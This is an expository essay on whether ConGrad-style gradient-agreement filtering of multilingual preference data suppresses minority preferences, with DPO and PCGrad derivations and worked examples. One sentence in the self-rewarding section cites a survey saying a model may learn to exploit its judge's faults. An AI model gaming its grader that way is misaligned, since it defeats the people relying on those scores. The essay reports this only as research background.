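# Does filtering preference data by gradient agreement silence minority preferences?

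## Preference data, gradients and what it means to silence a minority

Preference alignment is a late stage in training a language model. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text, collect judgements about which of two answers is better, and adjust the model to make answers like the better ones more likely. The judgements come from many people, often in many languages, but developers usually use them to produce one model for everybody.

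Some recent methods handle the resulting disagreement with an agreement filter. The filter compares the direction in which each judgement would push the model with the consensus gradient, a single direction computed from many groups' data. It then keeps, drops or reweights the judgement according to how well the two match. *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a filter for training in ten languages at once. The obvious concern is that it discards preferences found only in a small language or a small group of people. Testing this requires some technical tools and a decision about what to compare the filter with, because ordinary training also favours majorities.

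### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The annotator may be a person or another language model. The pair does not record who the annotator was or how strongly they preferred the chosen response.

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Each response has a numerical reward, and the probability that a person prefers response a to response b is σ(reward of a − reward of b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))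 turns any number into a probability. In DPO the reward comes from the language model itself:

s(y) = β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from that copy. A response that has become likelier since the start has a positive reward. For a pair with chosen response c and rejected response r, the margin is m = s(c) − s(r), and the loss is

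loss = −log σ(m)

The loss is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. For multilingual training, Li and colleagues compute the loss for each language and average the results, weighting each language equally.

### Gradients and how to compare them

A language model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction, then recomputes the gradient and steps again. For one preference pair under DPO the gradient is

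−β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(c|x) − ∇log π(r|x) ]

A step against the gradient makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−m) is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, so the pairs that contradict what the model has learned so far get the most weight.

A training step taken for one group also changes the loss of every other group. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect for two languages with gradients gᵢ and gⱼ. With step size η, a step for language i changes the loss of language j by roughly −η gᵢ·gⱼ. The dot product gᵢ·gⱼ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step lowers the loss for both languages; if it is negative,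 the step lowers the loss for language i but raises it for language j. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine similarity, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (exactly opposed). With only two parameters, the gradients (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8, while (2, 1) and (1, −3) have one of about −0.14.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative, and most later work uses this definition. They add that conflict is not harmful on its own, because averaging conflicting gradients still gives the right direction for lowering the average loss. Conflict does harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other, so that it dominates the average, and the loss surface curves sharply, so that a step helps the dominant task less and hurts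 the other task more than the gradients predict. Cosine similarity ignores gradient length, so it cannot detect the first of these conditions.

If two annotators disagree about which of the same two responses is better, their gradients have a cosine of exactly −1. This follows from the formula without any measurement, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the sign of the bracket.

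### Federated learning

Much of the theory about combining gradients from many parties comes from federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for training on data that should stay on people's phones. The participants, called clients, may also be hospitals or banks. Each client computes an update to the shared model from its own data and sends only the update to a central server. The server averages the updates, weighting each client by its number of examples, and sends the new model back. Clients' data differ for legitimate reasons (this is usually called heterogeneity), and the server cannot look at the data to find out why an update is unusual. Because some clients may be malicious, researchers have designed robust aggregators, which are rules for combining updates that limit the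 damage a few bad ones can do. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 121 papers on fairness in this setting in *Fairness in Federated Learning* and warn that such defences can mistake a legitimate client with uncommon data for an attacker. An agreement filter poses a very similar problem, with languages or annotator groups in place of clients.

### What counts as silencing

Taik and colleagues also point out that weighting clients by data size suppresses minority contributions even without a defence. The same holds for preference data, so a model that serves a minority badly is not by itself evidence against a filter. From here on, silencing therefore means leaving a minority's distinctive preferences with less effect on the trained model than they would have had in the same training without the filter.

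Suppose ten people judge the same two responses, a and b, and nine prefer a. With all ten judgements in the data, DPO increases the margin m between a and b until the gradients from the nine judgements balance the gradient from the tenth. This happens when σ(m) = 0.9, at a margin of about 2.2. If the filter removes the tenth judgement, that person has no influence on the margin, which then has no balance point and keeps growing for as long as training runs.

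Even without filtering, that person would almost never see response b in the finished model if training ran to its balance point on this one pair. The ratio of the two responses' probabilities moves by a factor of e^(m/β), which is about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1 and the margin m is 2.2. Real training stops much earlier and spreads over thousands of prompts, but experiments show a shift in the same direction. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained two small models with plain DPO and tracked the margins separately for the most common and the least common opinions. The margins for the most common opinions rose, while those for the least common stayed negative and became more so.

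More data would not fix this. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, even with unlimited data, DPO ranks responses by how often a random annotator would prefer them to a random alternative, which largely ignores how strong those preferences are. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium ones. DPO ranks medium summaries highest, although long and short ones each have a higher average reward.

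The ten-person example shows three kinds of loss that discussions of filtering tend to conflate. A group's preference pairs can drop out of the training set, the group can have less influence on the direction of the parameter update, and the final model can lack the behaviour the group wanted.

None of these losses guarantees the others. If the discarded pairs only repeated what other groups' pairs also taught, the update hardly changes. A language might lose half its pairs and end up with better answers, because the discarded half of every other language's data had been harming it. A minority's examples can also stay in training and barely change the model's behaviour. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts that three annotators each had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. One of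 their classifiers kept dissenting labels in training by using a separate output layer for each of the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts, then averaged the 106 outputs to reach a verdict. On posts where annotators disagreed, its verdicts matched a minority annotator about 31% of the time, against 29% for a classifier trained only on majority votes.

### Three kinds of minority

"Minority" also covers several situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

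The first is a small language among many. French is widely spoken, but it makes up only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large open collection of chatbot conversations, according to *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's own collection. How much this matters depends on the averaging. Pooling all the pairs gives French 1.5% of the weight, while averaging by language, as Li and colleagues do, gives it as much weight as English. Even then, a preference peculiar to French speakers is outnumbered, though by nine other languages rather than by a mass of English examples.

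Balancing the data by language does not help small groups of annotators within one language, such as a religious minority or speakers of a regional dialect. Balancing by group is often impossible because the necessary records do not exist. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between pools of annotators, found that few datasets keep several people's separate labels for the same item. The popular HelpSteer2 dataset provides aggregated scores and no annotator identities.

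Last, a view can be rare within a group whose members are otherwise similar. Yao and colleagues give the example that members of one family may disagree about whether the availability of overseas products is good for the country. No demographic label would identify the dissenters. For related reasons, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, caution against treating language or country as a proxy for culture. They also show that a model can match the overall average while misrepresenting each group. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall 50%.

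### Why filter, and why worry

The case for filtering starts with the noise in preference data. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, and they favoured the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but people who contradict themselves about a third of the time are clearly supplying some unreliable labels. Cleaning the data helps, at least on the usual measures. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The best method overall dropped a pair whenever most of six reward models scored the rejected response above the chosen one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it raised the average score of the trained model's answers from 6.3 to 8.5. Reversing the labels of the same pairs instead of dropping them lowered the score to 3.2.

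Interference is a separate reason to filter. Hoang and colleagues measured the cosines between eight languages' gradients during fine-tuning. In Llama-3-8B the cosines repeatedly fell below zero, while in the more multilingual Qwen3-8B they stayed mostly positive, with occasional sharp conflicts. Resolving the conflicts improved average scores in those languages by 1.6 to 2.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Their methods adjust the gradients and discard no examples, so the results are better evidence that interference is a problem than that filtering would solve it. *Interference Matrix* (2025) likewise reports larger losses for a language when it is trained alongside languages that interfere strongly with it. Bad actors are another reason to filter. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that steer a model towards a chosen target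 by reversing a few well-chosen labels.

Shirali and colleagues prove a theorem that supports discarding disagreement when every type of user labels every pair. With more than three types, any DPO-like loss that reliably finds the best policy for the average user must ignore the pairs on which the types disagree. The strength of users' preferences still shows in how often the types unanimously favor each response. In a test with three artificial user types, training on unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the result depends on having a label from every type on every pair, which a filter that uses only gradients lacks.

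Yeh and Li define an unreliable label as one that marks the worse response as better, which presumes that one response is better for everyone and so counts a sincere minority judgement as an error. The grading has the same weakness, since a reward model also scored the cleaned results, and a higher score is not evidence about people whose preferences differ from its scores. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), on image generators, more explicitly sets out to "identify and suppress problematic minority samples". *Omni-Reward* (2025), which presents a benchmark and dataset for reward models, reports removing 15% of samples because the annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not agree on the better output. That may be reasonable quality control when each comparison has explicit written criteria, but it is less reasonable for contested questions. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier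 evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain, and at least some of that disagreement appears to be sincere. Muhumuza and colleagues took the posts where the dispute was only between "hateful" and "offensive" and compared the words that annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. Among pairs of annotators who gave different labels, 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words. This suggests that they saw the same evidence and drew the line in different places, rather than that they read carelessly. But with three annotators per post and no information about who they were, the researchers could not distinguish cultural differences from personal quirks.

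A filter can also select for disagreement. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes training a reward model for a minority group only on the pairs where the group disagrees with a general-purpose reward model. Between a third and a half of the data remains, and the method treats it as the group's distinctive preference.

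## How ConGrad computes a consensus gradient and filters by it

Within each language, ConGrad keeps only the preference pairs whose gradients best match a consensus gradient built from all ten languages. In each of five training rounds, the model writes and scores its own responses in every language, ConGrad halves the resulting set of pairs, and the model trains on what remains. ConGrad then uses the gradients from that training to build the consensus gradient for the next round. The first round uses every pair because there is no consensus gradient yet. Li and colleagues presented the final version at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026. It differs from their 2025 preprint mainly in how it compresses gradients.

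### PCGrad and Gradient Vaccine

The core operation comes from PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", which Yu and colleagues proposed together with their definition of conflict. PCGrad changes the training step itself. At each step it takes one gradient per task, and wherever two of them have a negative cosine it removes from each the part that points against the other:

gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

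Here ‖gⱼ‖ is the length of gⱼ. The new gᵢ is perpendicular to gⱼ, so a small step along it leaves the loss of task j roughly unchanged. Gradients that do not conflict stay the same. With more than two tasks, PCGrad adjusts each task's gradient against the others in random order, then adds up the results.

The gradients (2, 1) and (1, −3) from the earlier example conflict slightly. Projection turns the first into (2.1, 0.7) and the second into (1.4, −2.8), which sum to (3.5, −2.1).

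For two tasks with bowl-shaped losses, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad with small enough steps reaches either the lowest total loss or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed, which makes both projections zero and stops training. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients from random batches are noisy. On an image classification problem divided into 20 tasks, one shared network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks.

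Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Vaccine*, applied the same idea to languages. They trained models to translate 25 languages to and from English, and compared the languages' gradients on 3,000 sentences that had the same meaning in every language. Gradient similarity followed language families. The European languages formed one large cluster, with the Slavic languages as a smaller cluster inside it. In translation from English, Nepali conflicted with most languages outside its own family. Since the meaning was held constant, these conflicts came from the languages themselves. A low cosine between two languages' preference gradients may likewise have little to do with what their speakers prefer.

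Wang and colleagues also trained English–French translation alongside one other language at a time. French translation was better when the other language's gradients were more similar to those for French. Li and colleagues cite this link between similarity and performance as their reason for building a consensus. Wang and colleagues used it to motivate a different method, which tracks the usual cosine for each pair of languages and adjusts the gradients when the current cosine falls below it. PCGrad uses a threshold of zero for every pair, so it does nothing when the cosine for French and Spanish, normally well above zero, drops to an unusually low but still positive value. In a test with four languages translated from English, Wang and colleagues' method raised the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.5 under ordinary joint training to 23.9, compared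 with 22.7 for PCGrad.

One response to the finding is to expect different amounts of agreement from different languages. Another is to train similar languages together and dissimilar ones separately, as Wang, Adel and colleagues do in *GradSim*. ConGrad returns to a single standard for all languages.

ConGrad also moves the projection out of the training step. Running PCGrad on a large language model requires holding a full gradient for every language in memory and making several passes through the model at each step. ConGrad uses the projection only to compute the consensus gradient against which it compares each preference pair, and then trains as usual. This saves memory but handles conflict more crudely, because PCGrad would remove only the conflicting part of a gradient, whereas ConGrad discards the whole pair.

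### Where the pairs come from

Human preference data are scarce in most languages, so ConGrad uses self-rewarding, which Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). The model writes four responses to a prompt and grades each from 0 to 5. A response earns one point for relevance, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and so on up to a fifth for an expert answer tailored to the user. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, with the highest as the chosen response and the lowest as the rejected one. If all four get the same score, the prompt yields no pair.

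Li and colleagues started with 1,000 English prompts, assigned a different 100 to each language, and used Google Translate to translate those for the nine languages other than English. Ties then eliminated a fair number of pairs. Judging by figures in their preprint, about 790 of the 1,000 prompts produced a pair in the second round with Llama3-8B, ranging from 60 in English to 90 in Arabic.

The model receives its grading instructions in English for every language and writes its short justification in English, because it follows English instructions best. No Arabic or Korean speakers judge the responses. If Arabic speakers hold a preference that the model does not reward, that preference may never appear in a chosen response, in which case the filter cannot remove it. Li and colleagues acknowledged in their preprint that they had tested only synthetic preferences and suggested further studies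 with human annotations.

Some evidence suggests that models can usefully grade their own answers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, which started from English instructions, the model's agreement with human rankings of two responses rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over two rounds of self-training. Its answers also won more comparisons judged by GPT-4, another language model, but they more than doubled in length, which the researchers note may account for part of the gain. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, states that when the judge stops improving, so does the feedback, and the model may learn to exploit the judge's faults.

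To keep responses short, Li and colleagues add a term to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( m + α(|c| − |r|) )

The margin m is the same as before, |c| and |r| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and α is a small constant. If the chosen response is much longer, the loss is already low, so the pair has less influence. For example, when m is zero, α is 0.01 and the chosen response is 200 tokens longer, the factor that scales the pair's gradient is about 0.12, compared with 0.5 for responses of equal length. The length difference does not change the gradient's direction, because the lengths do not depend on the model's parameters.

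### From batches to a consensus

During training, ConGrad maintains a moving average G of the gradients for each language. After each batch in that language, with gradient g, it updates the average:

G ← γG + (1 − γ)g

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the weight of older batches decays. Li and colleagues do not give its value. At the end of the round, ConGrad uses the PCGrad formula to project each language's average against the other nine in random order. It always uses the other languages' original averages, even if it has already projected them. The sum of the ten projected averages is the consensus gradient.

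Very little data goes into each average. After filtering, a language has roughly 30 to 45 pairs in a round. The batch size is 16, so if each batch contains a single language, as the published algorithm indicates, a language's average covers two or three batches. A preference that appears in one pair out of forty hardly affects even its own language's average.

In the next round, the model writes and grades new responses to the same prompts. ConGrad computes the gradient of each new pair and its cosine similarity with the consensus gradient. If the consensus is (3.5, −2.1), as in the example above, a pair with gradient (1, 0) scores 0.86 and a pair with gradient (0, 1) scores −0.51. ConGrad then ranks the pairs within each language and keeps the top half.

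This procedure can discard pairs that agree with the consensus and keep pairs that conflict with it. Half of the Italian pairs are discarded even if all of them have a positive cosine, and if most Korean pairs have a negative cosine, some of those are still kept. The cosine also does not depend on how badly the model currently ranks a pair, so the extra weight that DPO gives to badly ranked pairs does not make them more likely to be kept.

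### Compression and running time

One gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at two bytes per entry. Storing an average gradient for each of ten languages would take 160 GB on top of what training already needs, so ConGrad stores the averages in compressed form.

Most of a language model's parameters and their gradients are arranged in large tables of numbers (matrices). The EACL version replaces each n × m table of averages with the product of two thin ones, n × 64 and 64 × m. This reduces a 4,096 × 4,096 table from about 16.8 million numbers to 0.5 million. When a new batch arrives, ConGrad multiplies the thin tables to recover the full average, adds the new gradient, and compresses the result again. It handles one table at a time, so only one is at full size. Compression uses three steps of power iteration, a standard way to find the directions in which a matrix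 is largest. For ten languages and Gemma2-2B, the stored averages take 3.3 GB per GPU.

In the preprint, Li and colleagues used a simpler scheme that multiplied each new gradient by a fixed random matrix before averaging. The directions it kept therefore did not depend on the gradients, whereas power iteration preserves the largest components of the average.

The compression still loses much of the gradient. Li and colleagues report that the recovered gradients have an average cosine of about 0.8 with the originals, so more than a third of the gradient, measured by squared length, is missing. This seems to do little harm to the ranking. They measured performance by how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. This win rate averaged 73.2% with 64 columns in the thin tables and 71.9% with 8, but fell to 67.5% with 4. However, an average win rate is a poor test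 of what happens to rare preferences, because compression discards the smallest components first, and a preference found in only a few pairs is likely to contribute a small one.

With Gemma2-2B, generating responses took 376 seconds per round and grading them took 170. Filtering added 70 seconds, and the training step rose from 169 seconds to 191. Over five rounds, the total rose from about 62 minutes to about 69, or 1.1 times the original. Most of that time went to generation and grading. A developer who already had human preference data would need neither step, and on these figures, filtering and training would together take about one and a half times as long as training without filtering.

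### How much weight each language gets

Each language's average counts once in the sum, regardless of how many people speak the language. This gives small languages more weight than pooling all the data would, but no more than they get in the unfiltered baseline, which also weights the languages equally.

Giving each language one vote also gives more votes to language families with more members in the set. Six of the ten languages (Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, French, English and German) belong to the Romance and Germanic branches, which Wang and colleagues treat as a single group. If preference gradients cluster as translation gradients do, which nobody has yet shown, Arabic and Korean would each face a bloc of six. Arabic would then be more likely than Italian to be in the minority, despite having far more speakers, because it has no close relative in the set.

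A language with a longer average gradient also has more influence on the consensus, because ConGrad adds the averages without first scaling them to equal length. In the two-language example, the consensus (3.5, −2.1) has a cosine of 0.54 with the first language's gradient, (2, 1), and 0.76 with the second's, (1, −3). If the second gradient becomes three times as long without changing direction, these cosines become 0.22 and 0.93. Yu and colleagues had warned that long gradients can dominate an average, and projection does not prevent this. ConGrad treats length inconsistently, since its scoring step uses the cosine, which ignores the length of each pair's gradient.

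Li and colleagues report no gradient lengths, so the actual weights are unknown and it is hard to say which languages benefit. A language in which the model ranks many pairs wrongly will tend to have longer gradients, and that could well be a small language. But if a language's pairs have gradients that point in different directions, they partly cancel and the average is shorter. The number of batches can also matter. If the moving average starts from zero each round and γ is 0.9, a language with three similar batches gets an average about 43% longer than a language with two.

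ConGrad's clearest protection is its per-group quota, which keeps half of each language's pairs. If ConGrad ranked all the pairs in one pool, a language far from the others could lose nearly all of its pairs, perhaps only because of its grammar and vocabulary. But the quota doesn't protect a minority within a language. Of 82 Chinese pairs, for example, ConGrad keeps 41, and it chooses them using a direction computed from all ten languages.

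### Feedback between rounds

The filter also affects the consensus gradients that ConGrad computes later. The first consensus comes from unfiltered training, and ConGrad uses it to select the pairs for round two. From then on, the model trains only on selected pairs, so the pairs just removed contribute nothing to the averages that make up the next consensus.

Suppose that in every language six pairs in ten have the gradient (1, 0) and the other four have (0, 1). The first consensus points along (0.6, 0.4), and the two kinds of pair score 0.83 and 0.55. Real gradients are noisy, so some of the less common pairs would still reach the top half. If nine in ten of the selected pairs are the more common kind, the next consensus points along (0.9, 0.1), the scores become 0.99 and 0.11, and fewer of the less common pairs will reach the top half. A preference behind 40% of the pairs can therefore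 lose most of its influence in two rounds of filtering.

The feedback loop matters less for a preference found in only one language out of ten, because the first consensus gradient already contains very little of it and its pairs score poorly from the start. Sizeable minority preferences spread across several languages are the most exposed to the loop.

There is a second feedback loop because the model writes and grades the next round's responses. If it has trained on pairs close to the consensus, it will probably produce more of them. Some of this narrowing would happen without a filter, so only the additional narrowing counts as silencing by the filter. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version of self-rewarding in which the reward for a response is the log of the probability that the model already gives it. In that version, training shifts probability towards responses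 that were already likely.

The strength of the first loop depends on whether the moving averages reset each round, which Li and colleagues leave unclear. Their text describes the averages as belonging to a single round, but their published algorithm sets them to zero only once, before the first round. Without a reset, the unfiltered first round keeps some influence. With three batches per round, one more round shrinks the old average's contribution to 73% of its former size if γ is 0.9, and to 12.5% if γ is 0.5.

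Li and colleagues report win rates for every round but not how the consensus or the discarded pairs change, so the size of the effect is unknown. Measuring it would take little extra compute. The filtering step already computes a gradient for every new pair, including those it discards, so building a second consensus from all the pairs would need no further passes through the model.

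## The geometry of which samples an agreement filter drops

An agreement filter keeps or drops a preference pair according to the angle between the pair's gradient and the consensus gradient. In a simple enough model, we can calculate exactly which pairs it drops. The calculations below do not come from any published paper. Most of them assume that everyone in a group has the same gradient, which is never true of real data, so they show what the effect depends on but not how large it is in a trained model.

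### When a minority opposes the average

Suppose that all the majority's pairs have the gradient s + d and all the minority's pairs have s − d, with s and d at right angles. The shared component s might represent answering the question in clear prose, which both groups want, and the distinctive component d might represent formality, which the majority wants more of and the minority wants less of. Any two gradients of equal length can be written this way, because half their sum and half their difference are at right angles.

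If the minority supplies a share p of the pairs, the average gradient is

(1 − p)(s + d) + p(s − d) = s + (1 − 2p)d

The dot product of s and d is zero, so the dot product of a minority gradient with the average is

(s − d)·(s + (1 − 2p)d) = ‖s‖² − (1 − 2p)‖d‖²

This is negative, meaning that minority pairs oppose the average, when ‖d‖²/‖s‖² is greater than 1/(1 − 2p).

| Minority share p | Average gradient | Minority opposes it when ‖d‖²/‖s‖² exceeds | Same threshold as a cosine between the groups |
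|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | s + 0.8d | 1.25 | −0.11 |
| 30% | s + 0.4d | 2.5 | −0.43 |
| 45% | s + 0.1d | 10 | −0.82 |

The last column is −p/(1 − p). Because the minority's gradients are part of the average, the minority can agree with the average even when it conflicts with the majority (that is, when the cosine between their gradients is negative). A minority of 45% opposes the average only if its gradients are almost the reverse of the majority's, while a mild conflict is enough for a minority of 10%.

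The threshold also depends on gradient length. If the minority's gradients are three times as long as the majority's, a 10% minority has the same threshold as a 25% minority whose gradients match the majority's in length. DPO gives longer gradients to pairs the model ranks badly, so a neglected minority gains weight during training. In the earlier ten-person example, the lone dissenter's gradient is nine times as long as anyone else's by the time training reaches the balance point.

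Group size also affects which examples a filter from privacy research removes, although that filter works differently. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a defence that removes training examples to stop a model from memorising them. The test used handwritten digits, coloured so that each class had a common and a rare colour. The defence marked rare-colour digits for removal more often than common-colour ones, and the gap narrowed as the rare colour's share rose from 0.5% to 25%. The paper calls this bias "in some sense definitional", because a model has to memorise unusual examples more than typical ones.

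### Ranking is harsher than a cutoff

The threshold matters for a filter that drops only pairs with a negative cosine. ConGrad keeps a fixed fraction of the pairs, so it can drop a pair merely because others score higher. In the model above, minority pairs always score lower than majority pairs. Suppose the minority share is 10%. If s and d are equally long, a minority pair has a cosine of 0.11 with the average and a majority pair has one of 0.99. If ‖d‖² is only a tenth of ‖s‖², the cosines are 0.85 and almost 1. In both cases, a filter that ranks all the pairs together and keeps the top half would drop every minority pair.

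The minority can also rank last without disagreeing with the majority. It may want something that the majority is indifferent to, such as answers that use a regional dialect correctly. Suppose the majority's gradient is s and the minority's is s + e, where e is perpendicular to s and has the same length. For a 10% minority, the cosine with the average gradient is 0.77 for the minority and 0.995 for the majority. The minority therefore ranks last, even though PCGrad would leave both gradients unchanged because they do not conflict.

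How much a minority loses to the filter depends on what it would have had without it. In a single update, filtering changes most for large minorities and for minorities whose preferences nobody else opposes. Where the groups want opposite things, removing the minority's pairs changes the update from s + (1 − 2p)d to s + d. For a 10% minority, the weight on the majority's preference rises from 0.8 to 1, which is a small change because the unfiltered update already went against the minority. For a 45% minority, it rises from 0.1 to 1, so the majority's preference gets full weight where the two groups had nearly cancelled out. Where the majority is indifferent, the weight on e falls from p to zero. Without the filter, nothing opposes e, so many small steps can add up to a learned behaviour, but the filter removes those steps.

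Small minorities with opposed preferences may lose more over a whole training run than a single update suggests. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) studies training without a filter. It splits the loss into a majority part and a much smaller minority part, and proves that a step against the total gradient lowers the majority's loss almost everywhere. The exceptions are small regions around the points where the majority's gradient is zero, and in those regions the step does not raise the minority's loss and usually lowers it. The model therefore tends to fit the majority's data first and the minority's data later, once the majority's gradient is small.

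Bachoc and colleagues illustrate this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, after cutting one class to 1% of its images. An image classifier's accuracy on that class stayed near zero for about 60 passes through the data. The classifier took almost four times as long to reach 90% accuracy on the rare class as to reach 90% overall. A filter that removes the minority's examples from the start also prevents this late learning. But preference training is usually short, and ConGrad makes only one pass over the pairs in each round, so even unfiltered training might stop before the model learns the minority's preferences.

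### Ten languages, one of them different

ConGrad applies PCGrad's projection before summing the languages' gradients. To see the effect, suppose nine languages share the gradient a = (1, 0) and the tenth has b = (−0.5, 0.866). Both gradients have length 1, and their cosine is −0.5, well below the threshold of −0.11 for a 10% minority.

The plain sum is

9a + b = (8.5, 0.866)

which has length 8.54. Its dot product with b is −4.25 + 0.75 = −3.5, so the tenth language scores −3.5/8.54 = −0.41. Its dot product with a is 8.5, so each of the other nine scores 8.5/8.54 = 0.99.

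PCGrad adjusts each language's gradient in turn:

- Each of the nine conflicts with b, so a becomes a + 0.5b = (0.75, 0.433). This is at right angles to b and still agrees with a, so the other eight languages cause no further change.
- The tenth conflicts with a, so b becomes b + 0.5a = (0, 0.866). This is at right angles to a, so after the first projection the remaining eight languages leave it alone.

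The random order in which PCGrad makes its comparisons has no effect here. The consensus gradient is

9 × (0.75, 0.433) + (0, 0.866) = (6.75, 4.763)

with length 8.26. Its dot product with b is −3.375 + 4.125 = 0.75, which gives a score of 0.75/8.26 = 0.09. Its dot product with a is 6.75, which gives 6.75/8.26 = 0.82.

The projection therefore ends the opposition, raising the tenth language's score to slightly above zero, but the majority's score is nine times as large. This ratio is the same for any negative cosine above −1, because projection makes each language's gradient perpendicular to the other side's original gradient. The score for a then comes only from the nine languages that share it, and the score for b only from the one language that has it, so the ratio of the scores equals the ratio of the number of languages on each side.

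Other ways of building a consensus would treat the tenth language better. Hoang and colleagues update a multilingual model with several methods, including the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which finds the shortest weighted average of the languages' gradients. They prove that this average, unless it is zero, has a positive dot product with every language's gradient. In the ten-language example, the shortest average lies halfway between a and b.

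| Consensus gradient | Score of the nine languages | Score of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.99 | −0.41 |
| Sum after PCGrad | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| MGDA | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With MGDA, one language gets as much weight as the other nine combined. That would protect a sincere minority, but it would give the same weight to a language whose gradient differed only because poor translation had garbled its prompts. Hoang and colleagues apply MGDA to updates and don't use it to filter data.

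### One ranking or ten

Suppose each of the ten languages has 100 pairs and the filter keeps half of all the pairs. If it ranks all 1,000 in one pool, the nine similar languages fill all 500 places and the tenth disappears from the training set. This happens with the plain sum and also after PCGrad, because the tenth language's agreement of 0.09 is still lower than the others' 0.82. If the filter uses a per-group quota, as ConGrad does, it ranks each language's pairs separately and the tenth language keeps 50, with or without the PCGrad projection.

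Experiments outside preference training confirm that ranking all samples in one pool can remove far more from some groups than from others. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tested methods that shrink image datasets by scoring every image and discarding the least useful. One method, which favours images that a model is uncertain about, gave some of the best average accuracies. But when it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it removed entire classes. It tended to remove the most images from classes where the model was already least accurate, and this harm was not visible in the average accuracy.

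Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a related problem with gradient scores for language models in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*. They examined LESS, which scores a training example by how similar its gradient is to the gradients of sample questions from a target task. With several target tasks, LESS takes each example's highest score and ranks all the examples together. But scores were systematically higher for some tasks than for others, so examples for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, filled the top of the ranking. Training on the top-ranked 10% gave an average of 44.4 over seven tests, slightly below the 44.9 from a random 10%. It was three points worse than random on a set of reasoning tasks, and it did not even improve MMLU.

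Dai and colleagues corrected this by putting the scores for each sample question on a common scale, then adding training examples one at a time, choosing whichever gave the biggest improvement where the current selection was weakest. The average rose to 46.0. Their groups were skills, not people, so the result isn't direct evidence about minority preferences. But it does show that raw gradient scores may not be comparable across groups, which is a good reason to rank each language separately.

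### What a quota leaves out

A quota fixes how many of a language's pairs the filter keeps, but not which ones. Suppose the filter keeps 50 pairs from every language, choosing those that best match the consensus. One language has 100 pairs, of which 60 are generic and 40 are distinctive. A pair is generic if speakers of the other languages would make the same choice. If the filter ranks the pairs perfectly, the 50 it keeps are all generic, and it drops all 40 distinctive pairs.

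Real rankings are noisy, which weakens this effect. Suppose the scores of generic and distinctive pairs follow bell curves of the same width. About 20 of the 40 distinctive pairs survive if the two averages are equal, about 11 if the generic average is one standard deviation higher, and about 4 if it is two standard deviations higher. A more accurate gradient comparison therefore removes more distinctive pairs.

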